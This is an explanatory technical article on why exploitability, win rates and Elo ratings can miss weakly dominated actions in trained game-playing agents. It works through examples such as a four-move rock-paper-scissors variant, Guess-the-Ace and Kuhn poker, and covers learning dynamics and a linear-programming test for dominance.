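# Testing trained game-playing agents for weakly dominated actions that exploitability and win rates miss

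## Weak dominance and the scores used to grade game-playing agents

Game theory studies decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. Artificial intelligence researchers use it to build and grade programs that play poker, Go, Stratego and many smaller games. They usually grade a program by how much the strongest possible opponent could win from it, or by how often it beats other programs. Both measures may fail to detect that an agent (here, the trained policy under test) habitually picks a weakly dominated action, which is one that never does better than a particular alternative and sometimes does worse.

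*Practical Performance of Refinements of Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Lisý, 2014) gives a small zero-sum example. Player 1 moves first and chooses a, b or c. After a, player 2 chooses d or e, and player 1 loses one point or two points respectively. Move b ends the game and gives player 1 nothing. After c, player 2 chooses either f, which also gives player 1 nothing, or g, which gives player 1 one point. A careful player 2 answers c with f, so b and c both give player 1 nothing. But if player 2 mistakenly plays g, c gives player 1 a point. So c weakly dominates b, although neither move can lose player 1 any points.

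### The vocabulary

The number a player receives when the game ends is the payoff, written u₁ for player 1 and u₂ for player 2. The game is zero-sum because the two always cancel: u₂ = −u₁. A pure strategy is a complete plan, with one action for every situation in which the player might have to move. Player 1 has three pure strategies here. Player 2 has four, since a plan needs an answer to a and an answer to c. Player 1's payoffs are:

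| | d and f | d and g | e and f | e and g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy, and its payoff is an expected payoff. A trained agent's network usually assigns a probability to each legal action at each decision instead. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two descriptions are equally expressive for players who never forget what they have seen and done, so a trained agent counts as a mixed strategy.

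A poker player cannot see the opponent's cards, so many different deals look the same to that player. An information set is a group of game states that the player to move cannot tell apart, and a strategy has to use the same action probabilities in every state in the group. The small game above has no hidden information, so each of its information sets contains a single state. Most of the research below concerns imperfect-information games, in which some information is hidden.

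A best response is a strategy that earns the most possible against a given fixed strategy. Against f, both b and c are best responses; against g, only c is. A Nash equilibrium (from here on, just equilibrium) is a pair of strategies (s₁\*, s₂\*) from which no player gains by changing alone:

u₁(s₁\*, s₂\*) ≥ u₁(s₁, s₂\*) for every s₁, and u₂(s₁\*, s₂\*) ≥ u₂(s₁\*, s₂) for every s₂.

The small game has four pure-strategy equilibria. In each, player 1 plays b or c, and player 2 answers c with f. Player 2's planned answer to a can be either d or e, because player 1 never plays a. The state after a is an off-path state, meaning that players who follow the equilibrium never reach it.

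Every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives player 1 the same expected payoff, called the value of the game and written v. Here v = 0. An equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least the value whatever the opponent does. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2022) points out that equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable, meaning that player 1's strategy from one equilibrium and player 2's strategy from another also form an equilibrium. So we can ask whether a single agent plays an equilibrium strategy without specifying its opponent.

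Now dominance. Take two strategies s and s′ of the same player i, and let t stand for a strategy of the opponent.

- s strictly dominates s′ if uᵢ(s, t) > uᵢ(s′, t) for every t.
- s weakly dominates s′ if uᵢ(s, t) ≥ uᵢ(s′, t) for every t, and uᵢ(s, t) > uᵢ(s′, t) for at least one t.

Checking the opponent's pure strategies is enough to establish dominance, since the payoff against a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs against its parts. In the table, row b beats row a in every column, so b strictly dominates a. Row c ties with row b in two columns and beats it in the other two, so c weakly dominates b. The exposing move is g, against which b earns less than c. The dominance gap is the difference between their payoffs when the opponent plays g, here 1 point.

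Player 2 can also play a weakly dominated strategy. Answering a with e gives player 1 a lower payoff than answering with d, so any strategy that includes d is weakly dominated by the same strategy with e instead. An equilibrium in which neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy is called an undominated equilibrium. Only one of the four equilibria above qualifies, the one in which player 1 plays c and player 2 plays f and e. Player 1 moves only once in this game, so each of player 1's strategies is a single action. In longer games a strategy specifies many actions, so dominance between single actions needs its own definition.

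### Why a costless flaw matters

A deployed agent meets people and programs that make mistakes or behave in ways its training opponents never did. If player 2 plays g with probability q, an agent that chooses c earns q per game on average and an agent that chooses b earns nothing. Čermák and colleagues measured this kind of loss in a six-card poker game called Leduc hold'em, in the bidding game Goofspiel and in randomly generated games. They matched equilibrium strategies against two kinds of imperfect opponent: game-playing algorithms stopped before they had converged, and a model of human error in which small mistakes are more likely than large ones. The gap between the best and the worst equilibrium strategy was significant, although none of these strategies could lose to a perfect opponent. Undominated equilibria typically did almost as well as the best equilibrium strategy. The gap depends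 on the game, and it disappeared in random games where neither player could observe anything the other did.

### Exploitability

The exploitability of a strategy is the distance by which its worst-case payoff falls below the value of the game. For a strategy s of player 1, Cloud and colleagues write it, in effect, as

expl(s) = v − minₜ u₁(s, t).

In the small game, move a has exploitability 0 − (−2) = 2. An agent that flips a coin between a and c has exploitability 1, because player 2 can answer with e and f. Moves b and c both have exploitability 0.

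Most papers grade both seats together. Player 1's shortfall is v − min u₁(s₁, t₂), where the minimum runs over player 2's strategies t₂. Player 2's shortfall is max u₁(t₁, s₂) − v, where the maximum runs over player 1's strategies t₁. Adding them cancels v, and dividing by two gives

expl(s₁, s₂) = [max u₁(t₁, s₂) − min u₁(s₁, t₂)] / 2.

Because of the cancellation, a tester can compute the score from two best responses without solving the game first. Neither shortfall can be negative, so a score of zero means both are zero and the pair is an equilibrium. Some papers skip the division by two and call the sum NashConv, so the same pair of agents can get scores that differ by a factor of two.

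That minimum or maximum is taken over every possible opponent, but only the most damaging one determines the score. A program can find this opponent exactly by fixing the agent's policy, which leaves the opponent with a one-player decision problem, and working backwards from the end of the game. At each of the opponent's information sets, the program weights the possible states by the probability that chance and the agent's actions lead to them, picks the action with the highest expected payoff for the opponent, and carries that payoff up the tree.

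Calculating exploitability exactly requires covering the whole game tree. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart et al., 2020) calls this barely feasible for heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes and roughly 10¹⁴ decision points. It is infeasible for the no-limit version, which has about 10¹⁶⁰.

Exploitability is still the main measure researchers use for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) in imperfect-information games where they can compute it. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) lists 24 earlier works, 19 of which report exact exploitability, mostly in Leduc hold'em, which has only 936 information sets. The paper adds exact calculations for five much larger games, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves. Each of the five has between about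 6 and 27 million information sets. It compares seven learning algorithms over 7,000 training runs and picks the strongest configurations by final exploitability. Its main finding, that simple general-purpose methods are competitive with specialised ones, is based mainly on exploitability, with head-to-head matches as supporting evidence.

Rudolph and colleagues make a sensible case for exploitability. Maximising average winnings requires a known distribution of opponents, which may not exist. An agent with zero exploitability that plays each seat half the time will at least tie on average against any opponent. Rudolph and colleagues add that, in complex games, agents with low but positive exploitability also tend to win reliably in practice. This tendency is empirical and does not guarantee reliable wins for an agent that keeps choosing b.

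Papers from 2026 mostly still use exploitability. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the average gain a player can get by deviating alone, and compute it exactly in their mid-sized games. *Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)* (2026) uses player ratings for perfect-information games and exploitability for the rest.

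Exploitability can still fail to distinguish strong agents from weak ones. Timbers and colleagues imagine a strong chess program that can be beaten by one clever line of play, and another program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, although the first is clearly better.

### Exploitability from a trained opponent

When the game tree is too big to compute a best response exactly, testers train an opponent instead. Timbers and colleagues freeze the agent, train a second program to beat it using reinforcement learning and search, and use that program's winnings in place of the best response's in the exploitability formula. No opponent can earn more than a true best response, so the result is a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling error.

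How tight the bound is depends heavily on how well the attacker suits the agent being tested. Against a Leduc agent trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method, the learned opponent found a NashConv of 4.46, about 93% of the exact value of 4.78. Against a simple program that always calls, in a larger poker game, it found only 69% of the true amount. A hand-built poker attack called local best response found 99% against the same program, but only 65% against one that plays at random. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes more generally that such a measurement is limited by the capability of the learning algorithm used.

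Holeček and Lisý (2026) illustrate current practice in *NashDreamer*. For their larger games, they freeze the agent and train ten attackers from each seat for 3,000 gradient steps each. Every attacker then plays 100,000 games, and they add up the best result from each seat. They warn that the figures are comparable only between agents attacked with the same budget.

This score therefore uses only the opponents that training happened to produce, all of them rewarded for taking as much as possible from the frozen agent. If an attacker finds no exploit, that is weak evidence that none exists. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) reports that the local best response attack lost heavily to its poker agent. This is encouraging, but it only gives a lower bound of zero on exploitability, which is never negative anyway.

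### Win rate and Elo

The head-to-head win rate is the simplest score. The agent plays N games against a chosen opponent, and the score is (wins + ½ × draws) / N. In poker, where the size of a win matters, testers report average winnings per hand or per game. Both scores measure only how well the agent does against the chosen opponent.

For very large games, testing against a fixed opponent is often the only option left. Fan and Farina note that researchers commonly choose an opponent the agent has not met in training. Similarly, *BluffJAX* (2026), a benchmark suite, uses exploitability for two small poker games and a fixed opponent trained for five million steps for larger games.

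An agent's score depends heavily on the choice of opponent. In the Leduc experiment of Timbers and colleagues, a near-equilibrium player won 0.72 per game from the trained agent, while a best response would have won about 2.39, averaged over the two seats (half the NashConv of 4.78). The near-equilibrium player won less than a third as much because it was not trying to exploit the agent. A poorly chosen opponent can also make an agent look stronger than it is. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that fixed baselines can reward brittle agents that have merely learned the baselines' quirks.

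The two kinds of score sometimes disagree. On 13-card Goofspiel, Holeček and Lisý estimated a NashConv of 0.168 for their new agent and 0.356 for the same learning method without their addition, but they saw no difference in win rate when the agents played each other. They trust the NashConv estimate more. The ranges across training runs overlap, so this comparison alone is not strong evidence.

Elo, a rating system that Arpad Elo designed for chess, condenses many such matches into one number per player. If player i has rating rᵢ and player j has rating rⱼ, the expected score of i against j is

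Eᵢ = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)).

Equal ratings give an expected score Eᵢ of 0.5, a lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91. After each game, the running version of the system adds K(Sᵢ − Eᵢ) to rᵢ, so the rating rises when the player scores better than predicted. Here Sᵢ is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step.

Schmid and colleagues rated chess programs from a tournament in which every pair played 200 games, half with each colour. They set the rating of one version of the chess engine Stockfish to zero, because only differences between ratings are meaningful. In Go, their agent was rated more than 1,100 points above an older program called Pachi, which gives it an expected score of about 99.8% under the rating formula.

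A single rating per player cannot represent a cycle. Three agents that beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, end up with equal ratings, which wrongly predict 0.5 for every match. Ratings also depend on who is in the pool, and Timbers and colleagues point out that a change in the population can reorder the ranking. An agent that plays b where it could play c gets a lower rating only if some agent in the pool plays g.

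## Why dominated play can leave every standard score unchanged

In the three-move game, playing b doesn't increase an agent's exploitability because player 2 always has a safe answer to c. In games where both players have to randomise, an agent can also play a dominated action in a large share of its games and still have zero exploitability.

### Rock, paper, scissors and a fourth move

Ganzfried (2019), in *Mistakes in Games*, adds a fourth move, Q, to rock, paper, scissors. He calls the result RPSQ. Player 1 picks a row and player 2 picks a column at the same time. Player 1's payoffs are:

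| | against R | against P | against S | against Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row R | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row P | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Row S | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row Q | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Rows R and Q have the same payoffs against columns R, P and S. Against column Q, the payoff is 0 for row R and −1 for row Q. So R weakly dominates Q, the exposing move is column Q, and the dominance gap is 1.

Now put two agents in player 1's seat. The RPS agent plays R, P and S a third of the time each. The PSQ agent plays P, S and Q a third of the time each. Averaging the rows gives their expected payoffs:

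| | against R | against P | against S | against Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPS agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| PSQ agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Player 2 can hold player 1 to an average of 0 by playing R, P and S equally often, so the value of the game is 0. Neither agent averages less than 0 against any opponent, so both have exploitability 0. Yet the PSQ agent plays a dominated action in one game out of three, and gives up a third of a point on average when the opponent plays Q.

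To have zero exploitability, player 1 must average at least 0 in each of the four columns. Solving these four inequalities shows that player 1 must play P and S with probability exactly 1/3 each, but can split the remaining 1/3 between R and Q in any proportion. These two agents are the ends of that range.

Ganzfried built the game to test a different definition of a bad action. He calls an action a mistake if every equilibrium gives it probability zero. All strictly dominated actions are mistakes, but Q is not, because the PSQ agent's strategy belongs to an equilibrium. So a tester can't catch Q by solving the game and checking that the agent only uses actions that appear in some equilibrium. Ganzfried adds a stronger definition to address this, but he doesn't expect weakly dominated actions to matter much in large realistic games.

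### The slack condition

RPSQ looks contrived, so it is worth working out how much the result depends on its exact numbers.

Let s be the agent's strategy, let j stand for a pure strategy of the opponent, and let w be the agent's worst-case payoff, the smallest u₁(s, j) over all j. Define the slack of j as the amount by which the agent beats its worst case there:

slack(j) = u₁(s, j) − w.

Suppose a weakly dominates b. Write gap(j) = u₁(a, j) − u₁(b, j), which is positive when j is an exposing move and zero otherwise. Now move probability p from a to b and call the new strategy s′. The agent's payoff against j becomes

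u₁(s′, j) = u₁(s, j) − p × gap(j) = w + slack(j) − p × gap(j).

The new worst case is the smallest of these numbers. The value of the game hasn't changed, since the game hasn't, and therefore

expl(s′) = expl(s) + maxⱼ [p × gap(j) − slack(j)].

The maximum can't be negative, because at least one opponent move j has zero slack and no gap is negative. Exploitability rises only if the loss p × gap(j) is larger than the slack for some j.

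In RPSQ, the RPS agent has slack 1/3 against column Q. Changing it into the PSQ agent moves probability p = 1/3 from R to Q. R pays 1 more than Q against that column, so the change loses 1/3. This equals the slack, so exploitability stays at 0.

This no longer holds if we change the payoff for Q against Q from −1 to −2. The gap becomes 2, the loss becomes 2/3, and the PSQ agent's exploitability rises to 1/3. An agent could still move up to 1/6 of its probability from R to Q without changing the score. A larger gap reduces the amount of dominated play that goes undetected but doesn't eliminate it.

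If a instead strictly dominates b, any probability on b raises exploitability, because the gap is positive against every opponent strategy, including those with no slack. An agent whose exploitability is exactly zero therefore can't be playing a strictly dominated strategy. Probability on a weakly dominated b also raises exploitability when an exposing move is already a best response to the original strategy, since that move has no slack.

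Imperfect agents leave more room for undetected dominated play, because slack is measured from the agent's own worst case. In another constructed example with the original payoffs, an agent plays R two thirds of the time and P one third. Its worst case is −2/3, against column P, and it earns 1/3 against column Q, so the slack there is 1. If the agent plays Q wherever it played R, it loses 1/3 per game on average against column Q, but its exploitability stays at 2/3. An opponent playing column Q can now profit from the dominated action, but one playing column P still profits more. Trained agents in big games nearly always have positive exploitability, so this case probably matters more in practice than the exact ties in RPSQ.

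### Equilibrium opponents never play the exposing move

If the agent's strategy is part of an equilibrium, an ordinary match against an equilibrium opponent cannot reveal the flaw, even though such an opponent is very strong.

Suppose s is an equilibrium strategy that gives b probability p > 0, and a weakly dominates b. Let t be any equilibrium strategy of the opponent. Equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, as Cloud and colleagues point out, so s and t together form an equilibrium. Now suppose t gives some exposing move a positive probability. The agent could then switch from b to a and gain

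p × Σⱼ t(j) × gap(j) > 0,

where t(j) is the probability that t gives to j. No such gain can exist in an equilibrium, so t must give every exposing move probability zero.

RPSQ is an example of this. Player 2's only equilibrium strategy is to play R, P and S a third of the time each, so it never plays Q. The RPS agent and the PSQ agent would get the same average score against it, however many matches they played.

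Every column holds the PSQ agent to exactly 0, so column Q is among player 2's best responses, and a best-response program might well return it. The reported exploitability would still be 0. To find the flaw, a tester would have to know that the RPS agent earns 1/3 against the same column.

### An offer that no good opponent makes

In games with several moves, the opponent's move that would expose a dominated action often comes before that action. Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games* (2006), illustrate this with a game they call Guess-the-Ace. A dealer shuffles a standard 52-card deck. Player 1 can either end the game with no payment or offer player 2 $1,000 for correctly guessing whether the top card is the ace of spades. Neither player has seen the card.

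Player 2 should guess that it is some other card, which earns $1,000 × 51/52, or about $981 per offer on average. Guessing the ace of spades earns about $19. But player 1 loses money on average by making the offer, whichever answer player 2 would give, and so ends the game instead. Player 2 never gets to guess, so either answer can be part of an equilibrium.

Miltersen and Sørensen used Gambit, a standard game theory program, to compute an equilibrium of the game. It returned a strategy in which player 2 guesses the ace of spades with probability 1.

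The slack condition leads to the same conclusion. If player 2 plans the sensible guess, its worst case is 0, which it gets when player 1 ends the game, and the slack against an offer is $981. Switching to the silly guess costs $962, less than the slack, so a best responder trying to take as much as possible from player 2 would still never make the offer. *Sequential irrationality and Nash equilibrium refinements* (Farina, 2021) makes the general point that equilibrium strategies are optimised against the strongest possible opponent, so the optimisation doesn't account for what happens in parts of the game that a player reaches only by mistake.

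A dominated action can also lie on the equilibrium path. Miltersen and Sørensen also solved a small poker game with three cards (ace, king and queen) in which a player who faces a bet may call, fold or raise by another dollar. In the equilibrium that Gambit found, player 1 checks with the ace, player 2 sometimes bluffs with the queen, and player 1 then just calls, despite holding the best card. Raising dominates calling, because an opponent who called the raise would lose an extra dollar. A sensible opponent folds instead, so the raise earns nothing extra. Players following this equilibrium reach this state regularly, since player 2 bets the queen a third of the time after a check. Collecting more games between strong players would therefore produce many examples of the dominated call, but none in which a raise would have won more, because player 2 would have folded.

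Researchers had already found this problem in working poker software. A player following such a strategy gives back any advantage it gains from the opponent's mistakes. Miltersen and Sørensen credit Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer, who described the problem when presenting a general game solver, and Alex Selby, who found essentially the same flaw when solving a simplified version of Texas hold'em.

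Search methods can create the same conditions artificially. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) studies programs that compute a rough strategy in advance, called the blueprint, and recalculate part of it during play. To make the recalculation safe, such a program can solve a modified game in which the opponent may either play on or leave with the payoff they would have earned against the blueprint.

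Their example is a coin-matching game. Player 2 secretly chooses heads or tails. Player 1 either chooses heads or tails, getting 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, or forfeits and gets −1. Forfeiting is strictly dominated in the full game. A blueprint that forfeits half the time and plays heads half the time has a worst-case payoff of −1/2. The value of the game is 1/2, so the blueprint's exploitability is 1. In the modified game, however, the opponent can leave, which makes forfeiting harmless, so the same blueprint counts as an equilibrium strategy.

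A tester who measures exploitability in the full game would catch this problem. In their experiments, Kubíček and colleagues sometimes more than halved the overall strategy's full-game exploitability just by choosing a better equilibrium of the modified game. A zero score in the modified game gives a tester very little information about which equilibrium the program picked.

### How many games a win rate needs

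Real opponents do sometimes play exposing moves, so win rates and ratings should eventually differ between the two RPSQ agents, but this can take a long time.

Consider a constructed opponent who plays column Q in 1% of games and splits the rest evenly between R, P and S. The RPS agent earns 0.01 × 1/3 = 1/300 per game. The PSQ agent earns 0. Single games pay −1, 0 or 1, and the variance of the payoff is about 2/3 for each agent. For a two-sided test at the 5% level that finds a real difference 80% of the time, the usual sample-size formula gives

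n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2/3 + 2/3) / (1/300)² ≈ 940,000

games for each agent. The required number grows with the square of the rarity. If the opponent played Q in one game out of a thousand, each agent would need about 94 million games.

Ratings are no more sensitive, because they are calculated from the same results. When a draw counts as half a win, a difference of 1/300 in average payoff is a difference of 1/600 in expected score. That is about 1.2 Elo points, a gap few developers would investigate.

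If the opponent instead always plays Q, the expected difference is 1/3 per game, and the same formula gives a sample size of about 63 games per agent. This is the main reason to make opponents deviate on purpose, for instance by adding trembles, rather than waiting for mistakes.

### Kuhn poker, where exploitability works

Exploitability does catch dominated play when good opponents have a reason to make the move that exposes it. Kuhn poker is the standard small example. The deck has only a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card. Player 1 either bets another chip or checks. If player 1 bets, player 2 calls or folds. If player 1 checks, player 2 can check too, which ends the betting, or bet one chip. If player 2 bets, player 1 calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

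Player 2 has exactly one equilibrium strategy. After a bet, player 2 calls with the King, calls with the Queen a third of the time and folds the Jack. After a check, player 2 bets the King, bets the Jack a third of the time and checks the Queen. Against this strategy, player 1 loses at least 1/18 chip per hand on average.

Now add a constructed flaw. Player 2 sometimes folds the King to a bet, with probability p, and otherwise plays as before. Folding loses one chip and calling would have won two, so the dominance gap is 3. The exposing move is any bet by player 1, and a best responder will exploit the flaw like this:

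- With the Jack, betting and checking both earned −1 on average against the unflawed strategy, so bluffing had no slack at all. Player 2 holds the King half the time, and each of those bluffs now earns 3p more. Bluffing therefore beats checking by 3p/2.
- With the Queen, checking earns −1/3 and betting earns −1/2 + 3p/2. Betting only becomes better when p is above 1/9.
- With the King, nothing changes, because player 2 can't hold it as well.

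Player 1 gets the Jack in a third of hands, so for p up to 1/9, player 2 loses an extra p/2 chip per hand. This loss is also player 2's exploitability. An agent that folds the King 2% of the time has an exploitability of exactly 0.01 chip. Above 1/9, player 1 also gains by betting the Queen, and the loss grows twice as fast with p.

Head-to-head results are less reliable even here. Player 1 has infinitely many equilibrium strategies in Kuhn poker, which differ in how often they bet the King. One of them never bets, so it would gain nothing from the flawed agent's tendency to fold Kings, however many hands they played. The one that always bets the King also bluffs with the Jack a third of the time, and it would gain p/6 chip per hand, a third of what a best responder gets.

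Gibson (2013), in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, ran a tournament in this game to see how far a player can get just by avoiding dominated actions. One entrant played completely at random. A second avoided dominated actions and was otherwise random. By Ganzfried's fuller account of the tournament, it never called with the Jack, never folded the King, and always bet the King after a check. A third also never bet the Queen, which becomes a dominated action once both players have given up those blunders. The other three were equilibrium players. Scores are in thousandths of a chip per game, averaged over both seats:

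| Player | against the random player | against the player with no dominated actions | average over all five opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | −270 | −174 |
| No dominated actions | 270 | – | 27 |
| No dominated actions, never bets the Queen | 187 | 31 | 43 |
| Equilibrium, never bets the King first | 111 | 55 | 33 |
| Equilibrium, bets the King half the time | 138 | 34 | 34 |
| Equilibrium, always bets the King | 166 | 13 | 36 |

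Avoiding a few blunders was enough to turn a heavy loser into an overall winner. The player that also never bet the Queen came first on average winnings and drew with all three equilibrium players. However, it isn't an equilibrium player, because best responses to the strategy described show an exploitability of 1/12 chip per game, averaged over the two seats. In this tournament, dominated play clearly lowered win rates, but win rates didn't reveal a different weakness that exploitability would have shown.

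It is unclear how much of this carries over to bigger games. Ganzfried points out that with four or more cards, the only dominated actions left are the obvious ones involving the highest and lowest cards, and these make up a smaller part of the game as the deck grows. His definition of dominance is strict because it compares every possible outcome after one action with every possible outcome after the other.

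### Training has the same problem

If no opponent plays the exposing move during training, the agent has no reason to drop the dominated action. Multiplicative weights, a simple learning algorithm, is an example. It keeps a weight for each action and plays each action in proportion to its weight. After every round, it multiplies each weight by e raised to a constant times the payoff that action would have earned. If actions a and b would have earned the same payoff, the ratio of their weights does not change.

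Let x(a) and x(b) be the probabilities of the two actions and q(t) the probability that the opponent plays the exposing move at time t. In continuous time, with the learning rate set to 1, the log-odds in favour of a grow at the rate gap × q(t). Hence

ln[x(a)/x(b)] at time T = ln[x(a)/x(b)] at the start + gap × ∫₀ᵀ q(t) dt.

The dominated action disappears only if the integral grows without limit. In a constructed case with two actions, a gap of 1, and q(t) = 0.1 × e⁻ᵗ, the integral never exceeds 0.1. If b starts at 50%, its probability never falls below 1/(1 + e^0.1), or about 47.5%, during training.

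If q(t) falls more slowly, as 0.1/(1 + t), the integral grows without bound and b does fall to zero in the limit. But bringing b down to 1% would take about 10²⁰ units of time, compared with 46 when q is fixed at 0.1.

Exponential decay is a natural assumption when the opponent is learning too and the exposing move is plainly bad for them. In Guess-the-Ace, every offer costs player 1 at least $19 on average. Suppose both players learn by multiplicative weights at the same rate, and each starts by choosing between its two actions at 50–50. Player 1 gives up offering before player 2 has finished learning what to guess. The equations for this constructed run have an exact solution. Player 2's final log-odds L in favour of the sensible guess satisfy

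L/50 + ln(1 + eᴸ) = 2 ln 2,

so L is about 1.07, and player 2 goes on guessing the ace of spades about 26% of the time. Player 2's exploitability is zero, but it would earn only about $735 per offer instead of $981.

Deep learning methods often add a bonus for acting randomly. While the bonus lasts, opponents keep trying moves that expose dominated actions, which can help remove those actions. But the bonus also pushes tied actions towards equal probability, which can preserve dominated actions.

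*Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) describes a case of the vanishing signal in repeated second-price auctions. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding exactly what the item is worth to you weakly dominates any other bid. The paper studies two bidders who use multiplicative weights. Whenever the bidder with the higher valuation bids above the other's valuation, all of the other bidder's possible bids earn zero and their weights stay the same. The two bidders don't end up at the equilibrium in which both bid truthfully.

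### What the guarantees about learning cover

Several theorems show that learning algorithms eliminate dominated actions, but most concern strict dominance, where the dominating action earns more against every opponent move. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023), for example, includes a proof that the replicator dynamics, the continuous-time form of multiplicative weights, eliminate strictly dominated actions. However, *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) shows that even strictly dominated strategies can survive at very high frequencies when players learn by copying each other and copying favours whatever is already common.

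Gibson proves results for counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the algorithm behind many strong poker programs. At each information set, CFR adds up how much better each action would have done than the agent's play, and favours actions with positive totals. Gibson counts an action as strictly dominated if some alternative does better whenever the opponents bring play to that information set. Folding the King in Kuhn poker is therefore a strictly dominated action, although a strategy that does it is only weakly dominated, since some opponents never bet.

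The theorem guarantees that CFR plays such actions in a vanishing share of rounds, or stops reaching them, if two conditions hold. The algorithm must not keep reaching information sets where no action has positive total regret, since its choices there are arbitrary. And the opponents must reach the information set with at least a fixed probability in at least a fixed share of rounds. Gibson explains that the second condition appears necessary because the algorithm weights each regret by the probability that opponents reach the information set, so learning stops when that probability is zero. Guess-the-Ace fails the second condition because player 1 stops making offers.

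Removing one dominated action can make another dominated, and so on down a chain. *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination* (Wu, Xu and Yao, 2022) studies how quickly learning algorithms work through such a chain when each player sees only a noisy payoff for the action it played. The paper proves that a broad family of standard algorithms can take exponentially many rounds, because experience from before the earlier eliminations delays the later ones. Its own algorithm, which gradually forgets old rewards, needs only polynomially many. These results cover only actions that do strictly worse against every combination of opposing moves, so they don't apply to Q in RPSQ.

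*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) covers many more algorithms. Under its central definition, one action empirically dominates another if the second has done at least as well as the first in no more than a small fraction δ of the rounds so far. A weakly dominated action that ties with the first in more than that fraction of rounds is therefore not empirically dominated. A domination-avoiding agent learns almost never to play empirically dominated actions. This class of agents includes those using multiplicative weights or fictitious play, in which an agent always best-responds to its opponents' past behaviour. When all players belong to the class, they learn almost never to play any action that repeated elimination of strictly dominated actions would remove.

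Ties count in the worse action's favour. If row R beats row Q only when the opponent plays column Q, and the opponent does so in 1% of games, the two rows tie in the other 99%, so R is far from dominating Q empirically. A domination-avoiding agent could therefore keep playing row Q instead of R without violating the definition.

Weakly dominated strategies do die out under some unusual learning rules. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (2012) studies rules in which payoffs affect the acceleration of an action's log-odds instead of their speed. A brief payoff advantage then leaves a permanent drift in the log-odds, and weakly dominated strategies become extinct if the players start without a bias. The paper notes that this result doesn't extend to first-order rules such as ordinary replicator dynamics.

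Smarter learners don't necessarily solve the problem either. *Observability, Dominance, and Induction in Learning Models* (Clark, Fudenberg and He, 2022) models large populations of patient players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and experiment when it seems worthwhile. The paper gives two reasons why dominated strategies can still matter.

One reason to play a dominated action is to learn how an opponent responds while losing little. In one example, player 1 can stay out for 0 points or enter cautiously or boldly, and player 2 then answers L or R without knowing which entry player 1 chose. The cautious entry always loses 1 point, while the bold entry earns 2 against L and loses 5 against R. Staying out strictly dominates the cautious entry, but a newcomer who suspects that most opponents play R may still try it, because it reveals player 2's answer for a loss of 1 point instead of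 a likely loss of 5.

The other reason is lack of data. In a three-player example, player 2 never uses one dominated action, but player 3 finds this out only when players 1 and 2 both experiment in the same game, which is rare. Most people in player 3's role keep wrongly believing that player 2 uses the action, and they choose a response that would make sense only if that were true. That response deters the other two from entering, so the observations that would correct the belief hardly ever occur.

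## Deciding which actions count as dominated

Before computing anything, a tester has to choose the payoff function, the set of opponents the agent might face, and whether to judge whole strategies or single actions at single information sets. Changing any of these can change what counts as dominated.

Whether an action is dominated depends on the payoffs as well as the rules. For example, a Go program might be so far ahead that it will still win after playing a move that gives away ten points. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, this move ties with every other move that keeps the win safe. If the payoff is the final margin in points, the move may well be dominated.

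Whether an action counts as dominated depends just as much on which opponents the tester considers. In the three-move game, c weakly dominates b only because player 2 might play g. If the tester considers only sensible opponents, who always answer c with f, then b and c tie. The safest default is to include every opponent strategy that the rules allow.

### Testing a whole strategy

Conitzer and Sandholm's *Complexity of (Iterated) Dominance* gives a linear program for deciding whether any strategy, pure or mixed, weakly dominates a given strategy s. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to limits on other weighted sums of those variables, and standard software solves such problems quickly.

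Let r run over the agent's pure strategies and j over the opponent's. The variables are the probabilities p(r) that an alternative strategy gives to each r. The program is:

maximise Σⱼ [Σᵣ p(r) u₁(r, j) − u₁(s, j)]

subject to Σᵣ p(r) u₁(r, j) ≥ u₁(s, j) for every j, with every p(r) ≥ 0 and Σᵣ p(r) = 1.

The constraints require the alternative to do at least as well as s against every opponent strategy, and the objective sums its advantages over s. The optimum can't be negative, because the alternative can be s itself. If the optimum is positive, the solution is a strategy that dominates s, and if it is zero, no strategy dominates s.

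Take the PSQ agent from RPSQ, which earns 0 in every column. Write r, p, s and q for the probabilities the alternative gives to R, P, S and Q. The constraints are:

- column R: p − s ≥ 0
- column P: s − r − q ≥ 0
- column S: r + q − p ≥ 0
- column Q: p − q ≥ 0

The first three lines give p ≥ s ≥ r + q ≥ p, so all three quantities are equal, and each is 1/3 because they sum to 1. The alternative therefore earns 0 in the first three columns and 1/3 − q in column Q. The maximum is 1/3, at q = 0, where the alternative is the RPS agent. No single row would work as the alternative, because R, P and S each lose to another action.

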